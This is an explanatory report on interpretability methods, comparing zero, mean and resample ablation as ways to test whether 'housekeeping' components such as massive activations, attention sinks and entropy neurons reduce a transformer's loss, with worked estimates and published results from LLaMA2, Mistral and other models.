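# Zero, mean and resample ablation as tests of whether housekeeping components in transformers reduce loss

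## What are housekeeping components, and how is a component ablated?

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer has many small parts, such as attention heads and neurons, which add their outputs to a shared internal state. To find out what one part contributes, researchers replace its output while the model runs, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how much worse the predictions become. This procedure is called ablation, and the replacement value is called the baseline.

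A housekeeping component is a part of a language model that carries very little information about the text and mainly keeps internal quantities, such as norms or attention weights, in a workable range. It may hold a large constant, absorb spare attention, or set the overall scale of the model's outputs. Housekeeping components are hard to test by ablation because the measured damage can depend almost entirely on the baseline, which is the value that replaces the component's output.

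### Next-token prediction and loss

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At position i the model reads the tokens before it and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the token that really comes next receives a high probability. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

loss at position i = −log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

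With natural logarithms, the loss on a token is 0.69 if the model assigns the correct token a probability of 0.5, 4.6 if it assigns 0.01, and zero if it assigns 1. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot of loss, and a model can lower its loss considerably by spreading its probability when the text is hard to predict. Many papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

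### The residual stream and normalisation layers

Inside the model, each token becomes a vector of numbers, 768 of them in the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The entries in the MLP's own hidden layer are its neurons. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that after n blocks

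h = h₁ + F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ

where h₁ is the token's initial vector and Fⱼ is the output of block j. This running sum is the residual stream, which Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, describe as the per-token sum of all previous component outputs. Addition has a consequence that matters for ablation. As Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, point out, an extreme value from one early block stays in the stream until a later block adds something that cancels it.

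Before a block reads the stream, a normalisation layer divides the vector by a measure of its own size. Llama models use RMSNorm, which, leaving aside a learned scale for each entry, is

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of entries and ‖h‖ is the length of the vector. GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean m(h) of the entries:

LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − m(h)) / √(Var(h) + ε) + β

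The vectors γ and β are learned, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a small constant.

In both formulas, each normalised entry depends on the size of the whole vector. For example, RMSNorm leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. If a component raises the last entry to 99, the normalised vector is roughly (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2.0). The first three entries shrink by a factor of fifty, although the component didn't change them directly. A component can therefore change the input to later blocks just by changing the length of the residual stream vector.

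After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### Attention weights that must sum to one

Softmax also governs attention. In each head, position i produces a query vector qᵢ, and every position j that it can see supplies a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. In the models at issue a position can see only itself and earlier positions. The head compares the query with each key, converts the scores into weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

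aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d′) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d′)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The number d′ is the dimension of the head. For each query, the weights are all positive and add up to one, so the head cannot give every token zero weight. If all hundred visible keys match a query equally badly, each receives a weight of 0.01 and the head outputs the average of the hundred values, which is usually not zero. A head can still output almost zero if nearly all its weight falls on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

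### Three kinds of housekeeping component

A massive activation is a single entry of a hidden state (the residual stream at a given layer) that is thousands of times larger than the median entry and nearly constant across inputs. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, loosely defining it as a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. The few entries that qualify are at fixed places in the vector and on a small number of tokens, chiefly the first token and, in some models, delimiters such as full stops. Sun, Chen and colleagues interpret them as biases, like the constant b in a linear layer Wx + b, which does not depend on x. The later account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues adds that one or two early blocks write the large values, the stream carries them through the middle layers, and late blocks cancel them.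 In between, normalisation flattens the other entries of the affected tokens, much as in the four-entry example, so later blocks receive nearly the same sparse vector from each of these tokens. On this account, the vector works like an extra model parameter stored in the stream instead of in the weights.

Attention sinks are tokens that receive much attention regardless of their meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the name in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* and traced the phenomenon to softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to one even when no visible token matches the query well. The first token is a convenient place for the spare weight because every later position can attend to it. Many models put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token there, which has no meaning of its own. A head is a sink head for a given input if it puts most of its attention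 on a sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe this as an approximate no-op (an operation that does nothing), because a large weight on a small value vector adds almost nothing to the stream. They think this protects the model from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging across many layers makes the vectors at different positions too similar. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) offers a compatible description of sinks as similar to biases on the keys, which store extra attention and may contribute nothing to the sum of values.

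High attention alone does not establish that a token is a sink of this idle kind. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats the mismatch between heavy attention and slight content as the essential property. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish two computations that produce the same attention pattern. In one, the sink's value vector is close to zero and the head suppresses its own update. In the other, called broadcast, the value vector has an ordinary size and the head adds a shared vector to many positions. That shared vector may carry information about the input, in which case "housekeeping" would be the wrong label. Their evidence on pretrained models comes from vision transformers, so it does not establish how often broadcast occurs in language models. It is safer to treat the no-op reading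 as a hypothesis about a particular head than as part of the definition of a sink.

Entropy neurons sit in the final layer's MLP and have large output weights but little direct effect on any individual logit. Stolfo and colleagues explain this combination through the last normalisation layer. Entropy neurons write mostly along directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero (its effective null space), so they make the residual stream longer without favouring any token. The normalisation layer then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together. For example, if two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Halving both logits changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. The same token still leads, but the distribution is flatter, which means its entropy is higher. Stolfo and colleagues regard this as hedging, which limits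 the loss when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) calls the same neurons "confidence neurons".

### Replacing a component's output

Let A(x) be a component's output on input x. It may be the vector that an attention head adds to the stream, the activation of one neuron, or a single entry of a hidden state. To ablate the component, one runs the model on x with a replacement c where A(x) would have been, and every later computation proceeds from c. If M(x) is the intact model's output and M(x, c) the ablated model's, the ablation loss gap is

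Δ = average loss of M(x, c) − average loss of M(x)

Researchers can score that loss against either the true labels, meaning the tokens that actually came next, or the intact model's own predictions. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the intact model's predictions and mentions true labels as a common alternative. The gap may be negative when scored against true labels, which means that the model predicts the text better without the component's real output. If the intact model's predictions are the reference, any departure from them counts as damage, even one that improves the prediction of the actual text. The choice matters for an entropy neuron because replacing its output may change the model's confidence on many tokens, helping on some and hurting on others.

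**Zero ablation** sets c = 0. One of its roots is pruning, the deletion of parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied the output of each attention head by a mask variable equal to 1 or 0, and switched off one head at a time in a translation model and in BERT, a language model from Google. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference to the translation score, and for 4 of those 8, removing the head raised the score. Michel and colleagues called a head redundant "given the rest of the model" if performance without it was comparable. Later uses of the method do not always repeat that qualification. Zero is the obvious baseline for pruning because a deleted head adds nothing to the residual stream, so the ablated model is the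 one the engineer would deploy.

**Mean ablation** sets c to the average of A(x′) over a reference set of inputs x′. It became prominent in circuit analysis, the search for the small set of components responsible for one behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. To test a proposed circuit, they had to turn off all the attention heads outside it. They objected to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output as an implicit bias. It also gave them noisy results. Averaging keeps what is constant across the reference set, such as the fact that a head outputs a name, and removes what varies, such as which name it outputs. The effect of the ablation therefore depends on the reference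 set. Wang and colleagues built theirs from the same sentence templates with three unrelated names, because averages over the original sentences would have preserved information that helps with the task.

**Resample ablation** sets c = A(x′) for a randomly drawn input x′ and averages the loss over many draws. It comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing precise hypotheses about how a network produces a behaviour. If a hypothesis implies that a module is irrelevant, replacing its activation with one from another input should leave performance unchanged. Researchers usually call a module irrelevant if the behaviour doesn't depend on which input produced its activations, though it may depend on their general distribution. This is a weaker claim than saying that nothing reads the activations, which is false in practice because replacing them with enormous numbers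 would destroy the behaviour. A resampled value comes from the module's own distribution of activations, whereas zero or even the mean may be unlike anything the model met in training. Redwood Research argues that ablating with either one evaluates a slightly different model from the one under study.

### Why the question needs a stated alternative

Suppose an idealised component outputs the same number k on every input. Its mean and every resampled value are also k, so mean and resample ablation leave the output unchanged. The ablation loss gap is then exactly zero, even if later layers depend heavily on k. Zero ablation replaces k with 0, and the gap may be very large.

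Real housekeeping components can come close to this case. Zeroing four massive activations makes LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, collapse, but setting them to their means does not hurt it. Both measurements are correct, but zeroing compares the model with one that lacks a large constant, while mean ablation compares it with one that keeps the constant and loses only its small fluctuations. Other comparisons are possible. Li and Janson's optimal ablation uses whatever constant gives the lowest expected loss, and one could also compare the model with one trained from the start without the component. Whether a component reduces loss therefore has no definite answer until the comparison is specified.

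## What does each baseline remove, and what does it leave in place?

Zero, mean and resample ablation remove different parts of the same output. To see which parts, split a component's output into its average and its departure from that average:

A(x) = m + d(x)

The vector m is the mean of A(x) over the reference set. The remainder, d(x), varies with the input and averages to zero. Zero ablation removes both m and d(x). Mean ablation removes d(x) and leaves m in place. Resample ablation also leaves m in place but replaces d(x) with d(x′), the remainder from another input.

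The same split appears in a model's parameters when engineers prune it. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) prune GPT-2 small down to the parts that one task needs. With zero ablation they delete a component outright, while with mean ablation they also add its mean output to the residual stream as a bias vector. An attention head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights, and the bias vector that replaces it has 768 numbers.

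If a component mostly supplies a constant, that constant may be all the model needs from it. Bhargav and Gu (2024) found such a case in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*. They trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences of vectors in which each vector is a multiple of the previous one plus a fixed vector. The attention heads in the middle layer had almost no direct effect on the output. When Bhargav and Gu replaced those heads' outputs with their means over 1,000 samples, the mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They concluded that the outputs hardly depend on the inputs, which is reasonable, although the error did double from a very low base. They also concluded that the heads are therefore less useful than the others. This does not follow, because the ablated model still received the constant, which may itself lower the loss.

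The reference set determines what counts as constant. If a neuron outputs about 4 on English text and about 0 on French text, mean ablation over a mixture of the two removes that difference, while averaging over English text alone keeps the neuron's signal for English. Averaging separately at each token position similarly preserves information about position. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats this preservation as an advantage of mean and resample ablation, because it lets a researcher isolate a narrow task and leave general grammar processing alone. It is a drawback when testing a housekeeping component, because the ablation leaves in place the contribution being tested.

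### A quadratic estimate of the damage

A second-order approximation can roughly estimate how much each baseline should raise the loss. The derivation is an illustration written for this report, not a published result.

Let the loss be the divergence of the ablated model's predictions from the intact model's predictions. If the replacement c equals the real output A(x), the divergence is zero, which is its lowest possible value. The slope at that point is therefore also zero, and the first term that remains in a Taylor expansion is quadratic:

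loss(x, c) ≈ ½ (c − A(x))ᵀ H (c − A(x))

The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the divergence with respect to the component's output, and measures how fast the predictions deteriorate as the output moves away from its real value. If H is the same for every input and every size of displacement, the average of d(x)ᵀ H d(x) is tr(HS), where S is the covariance matrix of A(x). This is the component's variation weighted by how much it affects the predictions.

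Zero ablation displaces the component's output by −(m + d(x)). Squaring this gives a term in m, a term in d(x) and a cross term that averages to zero because d(x) does. Mean ablation displaces the output by −d(x). Resample ablation displaces it by d(x′) − d(x), the difference between two independent draws, so each draw contributes tr(HS) and the cross term again averages to zero.

| Baseline | Replacement | Constant m | Variation d(x) | Approximate ablation loss gap |
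|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | removed | removed | ½ [mᵀHm + tr(HS)] |
| Mean | m | kept | removed | ½ tr(HS) |
| Resample | m + d(x′) | kept | exchanged for another input's | tr(HS) |

The zero gap exceeds the mean gap by ½ mᵀHm, the loss added by removing the constant. The resample gap is twice the mean gap because resampling removes the right variation and also inserts the wrong variation. Li and Janson call these two sources of damage deletion and spoofing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) draws the same contrast between mean ablation, which inserts the average activation, and resample ablation, which averages the effects of many activations.

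When H is fixed, the resample gap is double the mean gap, so the two methods rank components identically. If their rankings differ in an experiment, that is evidence that H is not fixed. The approximation also implies that m is the best constant, because any other constant c adds ½ (c − m)ᵀH(c − m) to the gap. Li and Janson note that the mean is also the best constant when the rest of the model is linear in the component's output and the loss is squared distance.

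None of this applies directly to loss measured against true labels, because the slope of that loss at the model's real output can be nonzero on a given token.

### Two components and two opposite rankings

In a hypothetical example, two components each output a single number, and H is 0.02 for both. The housekeeping component's output has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, while the informative component's output has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.

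| Component | Zero gap | Mean gap | Resample gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeping (mean 10, s.d. 1) | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Informative (mean 0, s.d. 3) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The zero gap for the housekeeping component is half of 0.02 × (10² + 1²), or 1.01, and the constant accounts for 1.00 of it. The housekeeping component is about 11 times as important as the informative one under zero ablation, but only one-ninth as important under mean or resample ablation. More data would not settle the disagreement, since the example has no sampling error.

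For a component that outputs a single number, the ratio of the zero gap to the mean gap is 1 + (mean / standard deviation)², because H cancels. This ratio is 101 for the housekeeping component and 1 for the informative one. A researcher can therefore use recorded activations to compute how much zero and mean ablation should disagree before ablating anything.

Zero and mean ablation should nearly agree where means are close to zero, and measurements in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) are consistent with this. The paper found that most attention neurons, the individual entries of a head's weighted sum of values, have outputs spread symmetrically around zero. Ablating a random half of these neurons in Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model, raised its loss against true labels from 1.89 to 2.43 with mean ablation and to 2.49 with zero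 ablation. However, a minority of the neurons are not centred on zero, and ablating a random half would not show their effect separately. The two baselines could therefore still disagree greatly about a few housekeeping components.

### Where the approximation breaks down

A fixed H is plausible only near the real output, and zeroing a large constant moves the output a long way. Experiments on the residual stream suggest that the damage often does not grow smoothly with distance. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports on interpolating between the activations of different prompts after the first layer. In trained models, the model's output barely changed inside certain regions and then changed sharply at a boundary, and a path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries became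 sharper with training and model size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes the flat stretches as activation plateaus, where small perturbations of normal activations have little effect downstream.

On a plateau, the damage looks more like a step than a parabola. The curvature at the real output is close to zero, so the quadratic estimate is far too low for any displacement that crosses the edge. A resampled value is about 1.4 times as far from the real output as the mean is, in root-mean-square terms. Some resampled values may therefore cross an edge that the mean does not reach, and the resample gap could then be much more than double the mean gap.

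Softmax saturation is another source of error. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, misses important queries and keys when an attention weight is on a flat part of the softmax. If only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid function of its score relative to the other tokens. Suppose that relative score is 6, which gives a weight of 0.998, and a replacement lowers the score to −2. Extrapolating from the slope at 6 gives a new weight of about 0.978, but the actual weight is 0.12. Sink heads put most of their attention on one token, so many of them may have weights in this flat region.

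Division by the norm has a similar effect. In the residual vector (1, 1, 1, 99), for example, RMSNorm shrinks each of the first three entries to about 0.02. Extrapolating from the slope at 99 suggests that setting the last entry to zero would raise the others to about 0.04, but they rise to 1.15, nearly thirty times the predicted value. In this example, the sensitivity measured at the real output greatly underestimates the effect of zeroing.

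Normalisation cannot fully explain the error in linear approximations, though. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares the accuracy of attribution patching in ordinary GPT-2 small, a fine-tuned copy, and a copy fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Accuracy was very similar in all three, so much of the error must come from other non-linear parts of the model.

H also depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the measured effect of replacing a component with its value on another input includes an interaction with everything that bypasses it. The interaction is

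δₘᵀ H̄ δ_b

Here δₘ is the change in the component between the two inputs, δ_b is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is the curvature of the output measure averaged over the region that the two changes span. The interaction disappears if the later layers are affine (linear plus a constant) over that region. In six attention heads of GPT-2 small, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the real and replacement activations. A component's ablation loss gap therefore depends partly on the other components.

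Measured gaps match the quadratic estimate better in direction than in size. Li and Janson ablated each of 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences with the right name. They scored loss against the intact model, as the derivation does. The average gap was 0.0405 with means, 0.0559 with resampled values and 0.0584 with zeros. Mean ablation did the least damage, as expected, but the resample gap was 1.4 times as large rather than the predicted two. The best constants they found by optimisation gave an average gap of 0.0035, about a twelfth of the gap with means, although no constant should beat the mean if H is fixed.

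In the Mistral experiment the discrepancy is in the opposite direction. Resampling raised the loss to between 4.52 and 5.88, an increase five to seven times as large as mean ablation's. This may be partly because Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacement values from random characters, random tokens and text written by another model. Activations on these inputs can have a mean m′ that differs from the mean m on ordinary text, which adds ½ (m′ − m)ᵀH(m′ − m) to the expected gap. Resampling preserves a component's constant only if the inputs it draws from produce the same constant.

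*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) contradicts the estimate. It reports that in convolutional image classifiers, ablation to zero was significantly less damaging than ablation to the mean. The estimate rules this out if H is fixed, because mᵀHm cannot be negative. A likely explanation is that many units in such networks output exactly zero whenever their feature is absent, so zero would be a value the later layers often received during training, and the mean might not be.

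### Values that the model never produces

The usual objection to zero ablation is that zero is typically off-distribution, so the damage may reflect the model's response to a strange internal state rather than the loss of anything useful. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation, acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) adds that an unusual zero may act as "a strong idiosyncratic signal" to the next component. For the housekeeping component in the example, zero lies ten standard deviations below the mean. Zero ablation alone cannot show whether the gap of 1.01 arises because later layers need the constant or because they merely react badly to its absence.

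Training can make zero ablation less unusual for a network. *The Hydra Effect* makes an exception for networks trained with layers randomly switched off, since they have already run with components missing. But such training can also make ablation results misleading. Redwood Research gives the example of a model with three modules, trained with random deletion, in which the third module takes over whenever the second is missing. If the second module's mean output is zero, zero and mean ablation both activate the backup and make the second module look irrelevant, while resample ablation leaves the backup inactive and reveals the damage.

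A mean can also be a value that the model never produces, such as 0 for a neuron that outputs either −3 or +3. Pochinkov and colleagues found neurons whose output distributions have two peaks in RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words, and proposed replacing a neuron's output with its most common value instead of its mean. In the Mistral experiment, this change reduced the loss slightly, from 2.43 to 2.35. Kramár and colleagues exclude both zero and mean ablation from their definition of a component's contribution because neither uses values that the model reaches.

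Mean ablation can make an irrelevant module look either useful or harmful. Redwood Research describes a model that predicts a number, and whose prediction happens to rise when an irrelevant module is set to its mean. The module then looks useful on data where the model's predictions are already too high, and harmful where they are too low. *Circuit Breaking* defends the mean for a different reason, as the best general estimate of a withheld value. That may be true, but later layers can't necessarily handle a value just because it is a good estimate.

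Resample ablation meets this standard for the component by itself, since every replacement is an output the component produced on another input. Li and Janson argue that it fails for the whole internal state, because the value of nearly any neuron can be recovered from the other neurons in its layer. Changing one neuron alone therefore creates a combination the model would almost never produce. On their view, practically every replacement of an internal component is off-distribution, so the objection does not count against zero ablation in particular.

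Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a simple geometric example to show how combining parts of two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also measured the effects of three common interventions in real networks, and all three moved the internal states away from the natural distribution.

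This reply weakens the objection but doesn't show that all baselines are equally sound. A slightly inconsistent combination and a displacement of ten standard deviations are both off-distribution, but they may have very different effects. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it triggers computations the model never uses on natural inputs. Li and Janson likewise focus on whether later layers treat the replacement as equivalent to the original, which is separate from how rare the state is.

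Distance from natural activations is a poor guide to which divergences are pernicious. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen then tested how well different methods could detect which interventions had produced the expected answer through a planted pathway, scoring each method on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two standard measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task, and never above 0.62 on any task. On the pronoun task, the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the sound ones.

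In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons leaving their normal range. In one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30%. Liu and Chen were trying to switch a model from one answer to another, so these rates may not apply to removing a large constant. They detected this dependence by forcing the neurons downstream of an intervention back into their normal range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. A similar test on a zeroed housekeeping component could show how much of the damage passes through abnormal activity in later layers. However, their test was unreliable in some models when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

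## Why does zeroing a few massive activations break a model that their means leave intact?

Zeroing massive activations removes a large constant that later layers use, while replacing them with their means preserves it. The first experiment to show this difference changed four activations in LLaMA2-7B.

### The original experiment

Sun, Chen and colleagues studied LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. In the 7B model, massive activations occupy two of the residual stream's 4,096 entries, 1415 and 2533. They occur on the first token and on the first full stop or newline, so most texts contain four of them. The 13B model also has them in two entries, but only on the first token. The researchers left out the BOS token, so the first token was an ordinary word or part of one.

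They intervened once in each forward pass, at the layer where the massive activations first appear (layer 2 of 32 in the 7B model and layer 4 of 40 in the 13B model). They replaced the activations with either zeros or their means, computed from 100 sequences of RedPajama, a public collection of training text, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They measured perplexity against the true next tokens on WikiText (Wikipedia articles), C4 (web pages) and PG-19 (books), and accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks.

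| Massive activations | 7B, WikiText perplexity | 7B, mean accuracy | 13B, WikiText perplexity | 13B, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these benchmarks, so the zeroed models do no better than chance. In the 13B model, zeroing raises the loss per token from 1.6 to 8.7, while assigning equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give 10.4. Setting the massive activations to their means instead raises perplexity by at most 0.02 on any of the three text collections.

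The infinite perplexity may be a numerical artefact, but zeroing still breaks the model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the 7B model without a BOS token, and zeroing raised its WikiText perplexity from 5.12 to 8,115.

As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed an equal number of activations of roughly median size, which did not hurt performance. The damage therefore doesn't come from overwriting just any few numbers at this layer. But the control doesn't separate an entry's importance from the size of the change, because zeroing a median activation moves it by about 0.2, whereas zeroing the largest massive activation moves it by more than 2,500.

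### Why the means do so little harm

The same researchers recorded how much each value varies over 100 sequences.

| Activation | Mean | Standard deviation | Squared mean / variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, largest | 2556.8 | 141.0 | about 330 |
| 7B, second largest | −1507.0 | 83.0 | about 330 |
| 7B, median-sized | 0.2 | 0.3 | about 0.4 |
| 13B, largest | −1277.5 | 14.6 | about 7,700 |
| 13B, second largest | −787.8 | 8.0 | about 9,700 |

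The last column gives the size of the constant relative to the variation around it. Under the quadratic estimate from the previous section, the zero gap should be about this many times the mean gap. In the 13B model, the zero gap on WikiText is 7.07, scored against true labels. Dividing this by 7,700 gives a predicted mean gap of about 0.0009, which would raise perplexity by about 0.004, a difference that would hardly show in a table with two decimal places.

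In the 7B model, setting the activations to their means does even less harm than the estimate predicts. Owen and colleagues measured a zero gap of 7.37, and dividing it by 330 gives a predicted mean gap of 0.022. That would raise perplexity from 5.12 to 5.24, but perplexity stayed at 5.12. Some mismatch is unsurprising, because the estimate is unreliable over a displacement as large as zeroing.

Normalisation is another likely reason. The standard deviation of each large activation in the 7B model is 5.5% of its mean, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these entries spike together in almost fixed proportions. This variation changes the length of the token's vector but not its direction. The normalisation layer removes differences in length, so later blocks never receive most of the variation that mean ablation deletes.

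Together, the two ablations show that these models need the constant but not its variation, which neither ablation could show alone.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also applied mean ablation to the registers of some vision transformers. Registers are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image, and earlier work had suggested that they collect global information about it. In the largest model tested, massive activations appear only on one register. The researchers replaced the entire state of every register after every layer with its mean over 10,000 images. Accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark stayed at 87.0% in that model and changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in three smaller ones.

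This intervention removes anything the registers might carry about a particular image, at every depth, so it is a stricter test than fixing four numbers at one layer. But without a matching zero ablation, it can't show how much the models need the constants the registers supply.

### How a large entry becomes an attention sink

The constant, which originates in an early MLP, matters because of how the next blocks use it. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this map moves the token towards a direction that an early MLP strongly amplifies. When they placed each item in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary at the first position, 99.65% developed massive activations. Position therefore matters far more than meaning, which explains why the values are so stable even when the first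 token is an ordinary word.

Only a few neurons produce the massive activations. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) zeroed the input weights of five neurons in the second layer of Llama-3-8B, about 0.0005% of the model's parameters, and perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.75 to 104.57. Keeping those five neurons and zeroing the input weights of all the others in the same MLP raised perplexity only to 10.15. In Llama-3.1-405B, removing five neurons raised perplexity from 1.41 to 1,786.

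The residual stream then carries the large values to the next normalisation layer. The averages for LLaMA2-7B show what happens there. Two entries of 2556.8 and −1507.0 give the vector a length of about 2,968, and the square root of 4,096 is 64. Leaving out the learned scales, RMSNorm turns the large entries into

64 × 2556.8 / 2,968 ≈ 55.1 and 64 × (−1507.0) / 2,968 ≈ −32.5

An entry of median size, 0.2, becomes about 0.004, so the next block receives a vector with two large entries and the rest close to zero. If the larger entry alone rose by one standard deviation, the pair would change only from (55.1, −32.5) to (55.9, −31.2).

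Zeroing the two entries has a much greater effect. If all the other entries had a magnitude of 0.2, normalisation would scale each to a magnitude of 1, more than 200 times its normalised magnitude before zeroing.

In the intact model, each attention head computes a key from this normalised vector, and because the vector is nearly fixed, so is the key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in sink heads, the queries from ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues observed the consequence in LLaMA2-7B, where from layer 3 onwards many attention scores between ordinary tokens were negative before softmax, while scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. Softmax therefore gave those tokens most of the attention weight.

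The value vector is nearly fixed too. If C is the set of tokens with massive activations, the head's output at position i splits into two sums:

oᵢ = Σ_{j in C} aᵢⱼ vⱼ + Σ_{j not in C} aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Sun, Chen and colleagues plotted the first sum for several short prompts and found that it was almost identical across positions and very similar across prompts. They concluded that it acts as a bias on the head's output. This interpretation fits their finding that a small GPT-2 trained with explicit attention biases develops no massive activations.

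On this account, zeroing does damage in two ways. The heads no longer add their usual constant, and the attention that went to the sink moves to other tokens, so the heads mix in those tokens' values. The zeroing experiment can't show how much of the damage comes from each.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested the link between large values and sinks more directly. In LLaMA3-8B they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the BOS token and left that layer's attention output in place:

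new BOS state = old BOS state + attention output

The BOS token's norm, normally about a hundred times larger than that of other tokens, then stayed within twice theirs. The sink rate, the share of heads that give the BOS token at least 0.3 of their attention on average, fell from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero.

This is good evidence that the MLP's output causes the sink. The experiment is less specific than the one on LLaMA2 because it removes a whole vector, not just the massive entries. Oh and colleagues trace the massive activations in this model to the second layer, so removing the first layer's contribution may work by preventing the second layer from producing them. The experiment measured attention, so it doesn't show how much of the rise in loss comes from disrupting the sink.

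Owen and colleagues argue that their results challenge the normalisation account. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with Dynamic Tanh, which squashes each entry of a vector separately instead of dividing the whole vector by its length. The largest activation was 47, compared with 1,416 in the ordinary version. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues made the same change in a seven-billion-parameter model. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, while the share of attention sinks rose from 46% to 61%. They conclude that the model had learned another way to use the first token as a stable reference point, which seems the better reading. The results show that sinks can form without massive activations in a model trained under different conditions, but not that LLaMA2-7B, which learned to rely on its massive activations,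 can switch to another method when someone zeroes them.

### Why some models hardly notice

The original pair of results came from two closely related models. Owen and colleagues repeated the test on 17 models that have massive activations, this time with a BOS token. They again zeroed the values at the layer where these first appear. For the mean ablation, they used one set of averages for the first token and another for all later tokens. The table shows some of their WikiText perplexities, along with the ablation loss gap from zeroing, scored against true labels.

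| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to means | Loss gap from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 | 54.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 | 15.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 | 7.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 | 7.5 |
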